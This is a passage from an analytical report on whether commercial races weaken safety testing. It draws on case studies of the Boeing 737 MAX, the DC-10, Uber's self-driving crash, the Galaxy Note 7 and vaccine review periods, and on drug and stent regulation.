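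Financial strain may explain some of the other results too. Hausman notes that reactors in competitive markets earned very large operating profits because they were much cheaper to run than competing fossil-fuel plants. Their owners could pay for maintenance and had plenty of future income to protect. Generic drug makers, whose competitors sell the same product, have less room to raise prices when costs increase. However, the more profitable industries also differed in how visible their faults were and how closely regulators watched them, so a comparison of so few industries can't separate the three influences.

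Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, offer more direct evidence on regulation. In the late 1970s, the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. At the same time, deregulation let them take over many routes from larger airlines. Rose reports that passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came from a decline in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which the new rules were likely to affect. There was no comparison group, but the timing and the causes suggest that stricter rules helped.

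Inspecting drug factories may involve a trade-off, because a plant may produce less while it corrects faults. According to Gies Business (2025), a business school at the University of Illinois, congressional auditors found a link in 2016 between unfavourable FDA inspections and drug shortages. But an FDA task force attributed 62% of the shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems, so the link may be partly due to faults at the factories rather than the inspections. According to GaBI Online's *Product recalls increase with increasing generics competition*, Ball, Shah and Wowak favour closer oversight and want the FDA to require more precise records of how companies make generics and how strictly inspectors examine the factories.

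## What the records of aircraft, self-driving car and phone races show

Accident investigators can question a company's staff and read emails written before anything went wrong, so they can sometimes find out who shortened a test and why, which studies of whole industries rarely show. Their reports on aircraft, self-driving cars and phones help trace what a rival did, which check a company then weakened, and who made that decision. The Boeing 737 MAX has the fullest records and the clearest link between a rival's move and a weaker check.

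### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told employees that the company would probably replace its 737 with a new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for over a decade, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. Analysts expected this to cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee wrote after an 18-month investigation.

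The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two new aircraft, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

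Boeing's race with Airbus did not noticeably shorten the 737 MAX's flight tests. The FAA certified the MAX about 13 months after its first flight, compared with about 14 months for the A320neo. A study that measured only testing duration would have found nothing wrong. Competition affected the MAX mainly through Boeing's promise that pilots of the previous 737 could fly it without simulator training.

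### How a sales promise weakened the checks

Simulator training is expensive, and airlines that already flew the 737 wanted to avoid it. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The programme's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

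That objective gave Boeing's staff a reason to play down anything new. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a computer-based backup to the airspeed readings, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator sessions. In June of that year, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". This evidence is unusually direct because Boeing's own staff recorded a commercial reason to attract less scrutiny, and did so more than five years before the first crash.

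Boeing later had several opportunities to reconsider the design.

| Date | Warning or change | What Boeing did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to react to MCAS activating by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic" | Recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but apparently never told the FAA |
| 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Kept the single sensor |
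| March 2016 | Engineers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed | Did not repeat its analysis of possible failures |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, staff raised the dangers of faulty readings and repeated activation | Colleagues dismissed the concerns |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most MAX aircraft | Postponed the repair until 2020 and told airlines only after the first crash |

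Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react to such a fault within four seconds, but Boeing had evidence in 2012 that a trained test pilot could take more than twice as long. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

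Two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved the redesign. Teal, the chief engineer, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly. He had relied on engineers who did not report to him. This looks more like a project in which warnings never reached the person responsible for acting on them than a deliberate gamble with passengers' lives.

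The schedule also mattered. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from the regression tests of the aircraft's electronics. These tests check that changes have not broken something that used to work. But the House Transportation Committee presents the cut mainly as a way to save money, and fewer hours do not by themselves show that the tests became inadequate. There is much stronger evidence that Boeing withheld results and skipped a new failure analysis.

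Boeing's promise to Southwest turned out to be a bad deal. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. A decision that saved $400 million would have lost money on average if it raised the chance of such a disaster by just over 2 percentage points. The true saving was larger, because other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training. Even so, the comparison suggests that Boeing badly underestimated the risk, and fear of losing its reputation can't make a company careful about a danger it doesn't recognise.

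### Certification by Boeing's own employees

The FAA authorises some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf, which lets it draw on their expertise and focus its own staff on other work. The company still pays these delegates, and Boeing's delegates were involved in several of the decisions above. One agreed with the plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system. At least four knew about the 2012 simulator result, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another accepted the delay in fixing the sensor alert.

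In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, during the MAX's certification, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how often that pressure changed a decision. Delegates who kept quiet didn't always break the rules, because the FAA didn't require them to pass on everything that might matter.

FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. Different FAA offices handled different parts of the MAX and did not always share what they knew. In a draft survey from 2020, 43% of responding FAA safety staff thought the agency delegated too much certification work.

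Oversight was already poor before the contest against the A320neo. Airlines worldwide had to stop flying the 787 in January 2013 after its batteries caught fire, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found similar failures by Boeing, its delegates and the FAA. Competition gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, and weak review made that easier.

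Inspectors with more independence might still have approved the aircraft. In February 2019, between the two crashes, a draft FAA review concluded that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The agency had estimated in December 2018 that, without a repair, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It made that decision well after the aircraft's release, so a rush to certify the MAX cannot explain it.

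### Other explanations for the MAX

Several former employees blamed changes in Boeing's culture after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. They said that financial managers had gained influence and engineers had lost it. Boeing could clearly have afforded more testing. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019 and paid $17.4 billion in dividends, according to research that the committee cites. A company that puts shareholders first might have cut costs even without competition from the A320neo.

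Maintenance and the actions of earlier crews also contributed. A mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed. MCAS activated on the next flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail. Their maintenance report did not mention this, so the crew on the fatal flight never learned how the previous crew had regained control.

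Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's broader judgements, such as how far Boeing had come to prioritise profit over safety. The emails, meeting minutes and contract terms are harder to dismiss.

### The 2020 reform law and its results

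Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, makes the FAA approve individual delegates, and penalises managers who interfere with the delegates' work. It also set a two-year deadline after which new aircraft would need a modern system to help pilots prioritise warnings. Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from that deadline, but required other safety improvements in return.

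Certification then took far longer. The smallest version, the MAX 7, first flew in March 2018, but the FAA did not approve it until August 2026. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the new requirements. The pandemic and technical problems also slowed the work. Before approving the aircraft, the FAA made Boeing update the flight-control software, improve cockpit alerts and redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

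The anti-ice fault is good evidence that the extra time was useful, because MAX aircraft already in service had the same problem. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption to deliver the MAX 7 before fixing the fault. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight.

Investigators traced the blowout to missing bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without the bolts. The reform law dealt mainly with the design of new aircraft, and even a perfect design review would not have caught this assembly error.

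The largest version, the MAX 10, won approval in October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, including a better way to detect false angle-of-attack readings like those that misled MCAS and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Airlines have three years to modify the aircraft they already fly. Both new versions are too recent for their accident records to show whether the law worked.

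The FAA has also begun to trust Boeing's inspectors again. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is fit to fly, whereas a type certificate approves the design. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing some of the airworthiness certificates. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA compared eight months of results and saw that the two groups had reached similar findings. In July 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's authority in full.

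Comparing the results is better than taking Boeing's word, but Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the agency was watching. The trial also covered finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design fault. Agreement about whether a factory has built an aircraft correctly is weak evidence of whether company employees will challenge the aircraft's design.

### The DC-10 and the L-1011

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011 were three-engined airliners competing for the same customers around 1970. When American Airlines chose the DC-10, the aircraft's backers expected the order to decisively defeat Lockheed, according to Plane Tales' *The Applegate Memorandum* (2023). But other airlines soon ordered the L-1011, and the two aircraft first flew within three months of each other.

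In June 1972, a rear cargo door came off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushing out of the cabin collapsed part of the floor and damaged the controls. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* found that the design allowed the door to appear closed when it had not latched properly. Everybody survived, helped by the captain's preparation. Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts that he had worried about the lack of manual backup controls and had practised for such an emergency in a simulator.

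McDonnell Douglas had seen the danger of the DC-10's cargo door before the plane first flew. During a pressure test on the ground in May 1970, a door burst open and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The company blamed the mechanic who had closed the door and added a small vent that was supposed to stay open unless the door was secure, but its engineers did not fix the underlying design.

After the Windsor accident, the NTSB recommended changing the door so that it could not appear locked unless the pins had engaged, and protecting the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, a blog post by a company that sells flights in military jets, gives the usual account of what followed. The FAA drafted a compulsory order but never issued it. Instead, the agency's administrator made a "gentlemen's agreement" with a senior McDonnell Douglas executive that the company would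 tell airlines how to modify the doors.

Fifteen days after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned his managers that more doors would open and aircraft would probably be lost. Convair did not pass his concerns on. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, its managers thought that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problem. In March 1974, a cargo door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The FAA explains that the cabin floor had no vents to relieve the pressure, so it collapsed and cut control cables to the tail. All 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas had finished building the aircraft three months after issuing instructions to modify the doors.

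Lockheed's L-1011 faced the same market and regulator as the DC-10 but never had a fatal accident of this kind. It also spent longer in flight testing, about 17 months compared with 11 for the DC-10, though Lockheed did not choose all of that delay, since its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in early 1971. More months of flight testing would not necessarily have helped the DC-10, because its door had already failed in a ground test before the first flight and McDonnell Douglas needed to respond properly to that failure.

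A compulsory order in 1972 would have embarrassed McDonnell Douglas while airlines were still choosing between the two aircraft, so the company had a competitive motive for avoiding one. That motive is much weaker evidence than Boeing's minutes, however, and regulators and manufacturers have also been slow to fix cargo doors when there was no close race. In 1989, a cargo door opened on a United Airlines Boeing 747, which had no direct competitor of its size, and nine passengers died. The FAA's *Boeing 747-122* notes that the NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after an earlier incident.

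Customers did not clearly reward the safer aircraft either. Airlines bought about 250 L-1011s, fewer than they bought DC-10s, and Lockheed stopped making the L-1011 in the 1980s. But airlines placed many of their orders before the Paris crash, so they could not yet know which door design was more dangerous.

### Uber's fatal crash and Waymo

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the car to stop safely.

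Uber had also weakened two safeguards. It disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking while its own software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In late 2017, it also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. In Tempe, that person was looking at a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists her inattention first among the causes. It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lack of oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

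The NTSB did not list competition with Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, among the causes of the crash, but court testimony and press reports provide evidence of a race. In Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, the court heard that Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving project until 2017, had told Uber's then chief executive that they were in a race and that second place meant losing. Five days after the crash, the *New York Times* reported from internal documents that Uber hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year and was preparing a demonstration for its new chief executive. The newspaper also reported that Uber's drivers in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles without intervening, while Waymo's in California went about 5,600.

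The two figures were based on different definitions and came from different roads, but the gap is too large to ignore. It makes Uber's decision to remove the second operator look especially risky. It does not establish that Uber did so to catch up with Waymo, since using a single operator was also cheaper.

Waymo was testing in the same part of Arizona under the same lax rules, and began some trips with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017. Weak state oversight therefore cannot fully explain Uber's failure. Waymo had been developing its cars since 2009, when it was a Google project, so it was further ahead and perhaps under less pressure. It published a detailed report on its safety methods in October 2017. Uber published its own after the crash, more than a year after Waymo's. The NTSB later recommended that the federal regulator require such reports from every company that tests on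 public roads.

Waymo's cars had driven only about 5 million miles on public roads by early 2018, so their lack of a fatal crash is weak evidence that they were safe. Roughly one person dies for every 90 million miles driven in the US, so an average human driver would have had about a 5% chance of a fatal crash over 5 million miles. The difference in how the two companies supervised their tests is more informative than the difference in deaths.

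### The robotaxi contest after Uber

After Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Waymo's main competitor was Cruise, owned by General Motors. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the full video. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software. Lawyers hired by the company blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

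Waymo expanded instead, and also issued several recalls. Its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describe software faults that its tests had missed.

| Recall | Cars covered | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the movement of a towed pickup truck |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates and chains |
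| December 2025 | 3,067 | Could pass stopped school buses |

Each recall covered more cars than the last, mainly because Waymo's fleet had grown. These recalls are also software updates, often ones the company has already installed, so they are a poor measure of danger. The school-bus fault is more troubling. School officials in Austin, Texas, said violations continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem. They asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and the company declined. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. That month, NHTSA began investigating another case, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California and caused minor injuries.

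Other companies have joined the contest. Amazon's Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, initially with an employee in the passenger seat. In October, NHTSA began investigating driver-assistance software in about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the cars had run red lights and broken other traffic laws while using it. That investigation mostly concerns privately owned cars that a driver must supervise, so it should not count as evidence about robotaxis.

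These recalls and investigations show that companies released cars with faults, but not that they did so because of competition. Waymo's researchers have also reported far fewer injuries per mile for its cars than for human drivers on similar roads. This comparison comes from the company itself, but if it is right, rapid expansion could reduce injuries overall even though some defects escape testing. Recall counts don't show this benefit because they leave out the crashes that human drivers would have had and the cars avoided.

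### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung put its Galaxy Note 7 phone on sale on 19 August 2016, four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7. Some of the Samsung phones soon began to catch fire. On 2 September, Samsung offered to exchange the phones for ones with batteries from a second supplier (Humrick, 2017, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*). Some of the replacements caught fire too, and Samsung abandoned the product in October.

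Engineers established the physical causes quite clearly. Samsung's staff tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, according to the Philippine newspaper Tempo, and the company hired outside firms to examine the evidence. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017) describes how one of these firms, Exponent, tested cells from both suppliers. In the first supplier's batteries, the casing left too little room for the electrodes and bent their corners. In the second supplier's, sharp bumps left by welding could pierce the material that kept the electrodes apart. Both faults could cause a short circuit.

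The evidence of haste is weaker. Bloomberg reported in September 2016, citing unnamed people, that Samsung had brought the launch forward because it expected the new iPhone to be unexciting. *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*, a press article, says that the second supplier introduced its fault while rushing to meet demand. If so, the supplier was probably rushing because the programme to exchange faulty phones suddenly required many more of its batteries, not because Samsung wanted to beat Apple to market. Samsung had also tested the original batteries in its own laboratory. The experiments on who pays the tester, described later, give some reason to distrust that arrangement.

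### The limits of studying failures

These products were investigated because something had gone badly wrong. When a race ends safely, investigators have no reason to obtain the company's emails, so the public may never learn that managers kept a countdown clock or that engineers complained about the schedule. Because such races are missing from the record, it is easy to exaggerate the effect of competition.

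Suppose 80% of product races leave behind documents showing intense time pressure. If that pressure has no effect on safety, investigators should still find such documents in about 80% of disasters. If it doubles the risk of disaster, the share rises only to 89%. Researchers could not distinguish between these possibilities with a handful of cases. They would also need records from successful products, which companies rarely publish.

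Hindsight also makes warnings look more obvious than they were. Engineers raise many concerns during a large project, and after an aircraft crashes, the relevant one stands out from hundreds of others that turned out not to matter. This is less of a problem for the 2012 simulator result, because Boeing's test pilot recognised at the time that the outcome would be catastrophic.

Case studies are better at showing how a race can cause harm than how often it does. Boeing's case is much stronger evidence of such harm than the others. Airbus threatened Boeing's sales, Boeing sold an aircraft that would not need simulator training, and its staff described MCAS in a way that would help avoid that training requirement. Uber and Samsung were also competing, and their products failed, but the evidence linking the competition to the failures is mostly circumstantial.

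Comparing competitors in the same race helps account for some confounders. Airbus and Boeing sold to the same airlines in the same years, so neither the market nor the intensity of the contest can fully explain why only Boeing needed MCAS. Airbus started sooner, and with an aircraft that sat higher off the ground, which left more room for larger engines. Boeing had to respond quickly with a less suitable design. Uber was also trying to catch a more advanced competitor. Both cases fit the idea that falling behind encourages risk, though the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak support for it. But the DC-10 was slightly ahead of the L-1011, so such a failure can also happen to a company that is ahead.

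Both companies in each pair were racing, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of racing. They show only that a race does not make a particular disaster inevitable. The company that avoided the disaster may have been lucky, and its product may have had other faults. In November 2025, for instance, Airbus ordered urgent changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after one suddenly lost altitude because of a problem in its flight-control computer. Researchers could test the effect of racing more fairly by choosing the races first and then following every competitor, including in races that ended well, such as the one for a COVID-19 vaccine.

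## Whether mandated review periods prevent shortcuts

During the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA told every company how long to follow its trial volunteers before applying to sell in the United States, so none could get ahead by stopping sooner. This kind of mandated review period sets a minimum time for testing or outside examination that all competitors must observe before release. The FDA's review clocks instead set a maximum, and approvals bunch just before the deadline.

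### How a common wait changes the race

In the earlier example of two identical firms, launching first took 30 units of profit from the rival, so both launched untested and earned 40 each instead of 50. Suppose a rule now stops both firms from launching until the tests would normally be finished. Skipping the tests no longer saves time and still costs an average of 10 in recalls, so both firms test. If the rule covers only Firm A, Firm B can skip the tests and take 30 from Firm A by launching first. Firm B then loses an average of 10 in recalls, while Firm A regains an average of 10 from customers who leave Firm B after a recall. Both firms started from 50, so Firm B ends up with an average of 70 and Firm A with 30.

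| Who must wait | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40 | 40 |
| Both firms | 50 | 50 |
| Firm A only | 30 | 70 |

A firm would rather have no mandated review period than be the only one to obey it, so the requirement has to cover every serious rival, including foreign firms that sell to the same customers.

The review period should also start only when the evidence is complete. Otherwise companies will race to file applications and use the wait to finish work they should have done first. An American law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug, after which the maker could sell it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. Reports of these defects arrived from Europe before the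 company could start selling the drug.

A reviewer must also be able to refuse approval, because a firm can otherwise wait out the period without testing. If the tests in the example cost 12 units, a firm would save money by skipping them and accepting the recalls. Any fixed period carries this risk, including the 30-day US review of AI models discussed later.

Finally, a mandated review period helps only if what happens during it can reveal the fault. Watching vaccinated volunteers for two months can reveal a side effect that begins within six weeks. The danger with the first polio vaccine was that a vial might contain live virus, which keeping it in a warehouse for two months would not have revealed.

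### Polio vaccine in 1954 and 1955

Jonas Salk's vaccine consisted of polio virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Before a large field trial in 1954, the maker's, Salk's and the federal government's laboratories agreed to check every batch. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) reports that two of the first six batches failed the government's safety tests and two more failed the makers' own. The trial's advisory committee postponed the start by four weeks. During that time the laboratories checked ten more batches and Salk finished injecting about 7,500 children with commercially made vaccine. None of these checks found a problem, and the trial went ahead.

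That pause met all the conditions above. It applied to every maker, it gave the laboratories time to run tests that could detect live virus, and the committee could have called off the trial.

The commercial launch a year later had weaker checks. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that the trial had succeeded, and the government licensed six makers the same day. The government's laboratory had been receiving records and samples since January, so the decision was less hasty than it looks. But the makers had sent records only for the batches they wanted to sell, so the government could not see how often other batches had failed. It relied on those records to release most batches and completed its own cell-culture tests on only about half of them. The field trial had used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, so its results did not cover every company's product.

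Within two weeks, children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories began to develop polio, and Cutter recalled all of its vaccine on 27 April. By late May, the Public Health Service had counted 69 cases among about 409,000 people injected with it, or 17 per 100,000, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 for other makers' vaccines. Time's *Medicine Cutter Verdict* reports that investigators traced the excess cases to 6 of Cutter's 17 batches. The final toll was much higher because vaccinated children infected other people. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* gives a total of about 200,000 infections, with around 164 people paralysed and 10 dead.

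A three-week pause after a small first release would probably have exposed the fault, because paralysis began between 5 and 20 days after injection. But it would have relied on injuries to children, about eight in a first group of 50,000 at Cutter's average rate. Better laboratory tests were safer, and the government introduced them in May. Makers had to take samples more uniformly and test at two critical stages, including after filling the final containers. The government also made the rules mandatory and assigned a scientist to each of the six factories.

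The new rules slowed supply. The government had released 10.5 million one-cubic-centimetre doses of vaccine in the first 15 days, many of them from stocks makers had built up in advance. In the six weeks after the new rules, it released about 1.8 million.

The Cutter incident is harder to blame on a race between companies. All six makers received licences on the same day, so none gained a head start by cutting its tests. The hurry came mostly from a wish to protect children before the summer polio season, though *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also mentions political pressure. Treanor's (2006) book review, *The Cutter Incident*, stresses that there were several causes, including a process for killing the virus that the makers did not fully understand. The incident is good evidence of how dangerous rushed review can be, but not of the effects of rivalry.

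### COVID-19 vaccines in 2020

The FDA published its rules for emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines on 6 October 2020. Companies had to follow volunteers in their large final trials for a median of at least two months after the last dose. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020) lists other requirements, including safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people. The agency also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, to help check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse.

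FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that side effects a vaccine plausibly causes generally begin within six weeks, so two months would give doctors time to observe and evaluate them. It might also show whether protection was fading quickly. Two months was still a compromise, since the FDA generally requires at least six months of safety data for a full licence, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing.

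In September, the heads of nine of the companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, had already pledged to apply for authorization only after a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. The pledge set no follow-up time and carried no penalty, but it made signatories less likely to lose the race to another signatory that had skipped its final trial. The FDA could back up the pledge by refusing to authorize a vaccine. Roll Call points out that the FDA guidance was nonbinding, and the agency's vaccine chief said that a median of seven weeks of follow-up would be acceptable. A company that ignored the guidance would still have risked a public refusal.

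The rule also constrained a government that wanted quick authorization. The White House reportedly delayed the rule for weeks because it made authorization before the November election unlikely, and President Trump called it a "political hit job". Without a published standard, the FDA would have found it harder to resist pressure from the White House.

Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the required two months of follow-up. The rule therefore delayed its application by about 11 days, or somewhat longer if Pfizer would otherwise have analysed its data sooner. The delay was short because most of the follow-up happened while Pfizer was waiting for enough volunteers to catch COVID-19. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

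By then, the evidence that both vaccines worked was strong. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 volunteers, half of whom received the vaccine. Eight vaccinated people had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. Moderna's trial had 30,000 volunteers, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. But neither company knew how long protection would last, and neither trial was large enough to rule out very rare harms.

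Several such harms appeared later. Severe allergic reactions emerged within days of the launch. In 2021, doctors linked the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. In the highest-risk group, teenage boys, it affected about one in 10,000 after the second dose. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which the FDA authorized in February 2021 under the same rule, caused rare blood clots. Federal agencies recommended pausing its use in April after six cases among nearly seven million recipients.

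A longer wait would probably not have revealed the clots. They usually appeared within about two weeks, and at the rate first reported, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people had only a 2% chance of including at least one case. Following the same people for six months would barely have raised that chance. Only a much larger trial or careful monitoring after release could have found the clots.

### Russia's early approval

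Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people. In a group that small, a side effect that affects one person in 100 has only about an even chance of appearing. The shortcut also gained Russia little time, since mass vaccination there did not begin until early December, about a week before it began in the United States.

In February 2021, the developers reported in *The Lancet* that the vaccine was 91.6% effective in a trial of about 20,000 people. Outside scientists questioned the data, but the vaccine does not seem to have caused a disaster like Cutter's. Approving it after testing it on 76 people was still reckless, since nobody could have known that it would turn out well.

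Russia's experience is one reason not to credit the two-month rule with the safety of the American vaccines, which might have been just as safe without it. Comparing 1955 with 2020 doesn't show that the rule made the difference either, because the later vaccines used different technology and regulators had 65 more years of experience. Cutter's problem was also limited to particular batches, and no amount of follow-up in a trial of good batches would have revealed it.

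A closer parallel came in March 2021, when a factory in Baltimore contaminated Johnson & Johnson vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's and ruined about 15 million doses. None reached the public, because quality checks caught the mistake and the FDA had not yet cleared the factory. The two-month rule played no part in preventing harm.

### The 1962 drug law

Longer reviews have also kept useful products from patients. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over human trials. The law also ended automatic approval after 60 days, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, although the data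 are crude.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises Sam Peltzman's influential 1973 estimate of the law's cost. Peltzman used trends in the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. His model predicted 41 a year, but only 16 a year appeared. He concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions would have, even after allowing for the ineffective drugs it kept out.

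Grabowski and colleagues object that this method attributes the whole shortfall to the law. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and doctors and drug makers had reason to be more careful after thalidomide even without the law. Better science had also made safety tests more thorough and more expensive. FDA officials argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant, but most independent lists of major drugs also showed a decline.

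To separate the law's effect from these other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Their fuller estimates are that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. These may be too low, because Britain also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies wanted to sell in America.

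So the law probably reduced innovation, though by less than Peltzman thought. Neither study measures whether companies took fewer shortcuts. Peltzman judged that Americans had lost little from hastily marketed drugs before 1962, but that was partly because Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market, so those few years without a disaster can't show how much it is worth to prevent one.

### How long to test coronary stents

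The most careful estimate of how long a wait should be concerns coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. American and European regulators both checked that stents were safe, but the FDA also required proof that they worked well, usually from a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town (2020) compared the two systems in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, using monthly sales to 788 hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

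Stents typically went through 28 months of trials with 1,313 patients before reaching the American market, compared with 19 months and 280 patients for European stents with published trials. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, while American doctors had 11. Stents that eventually reached the United States were available in Europe 10 months earlier.

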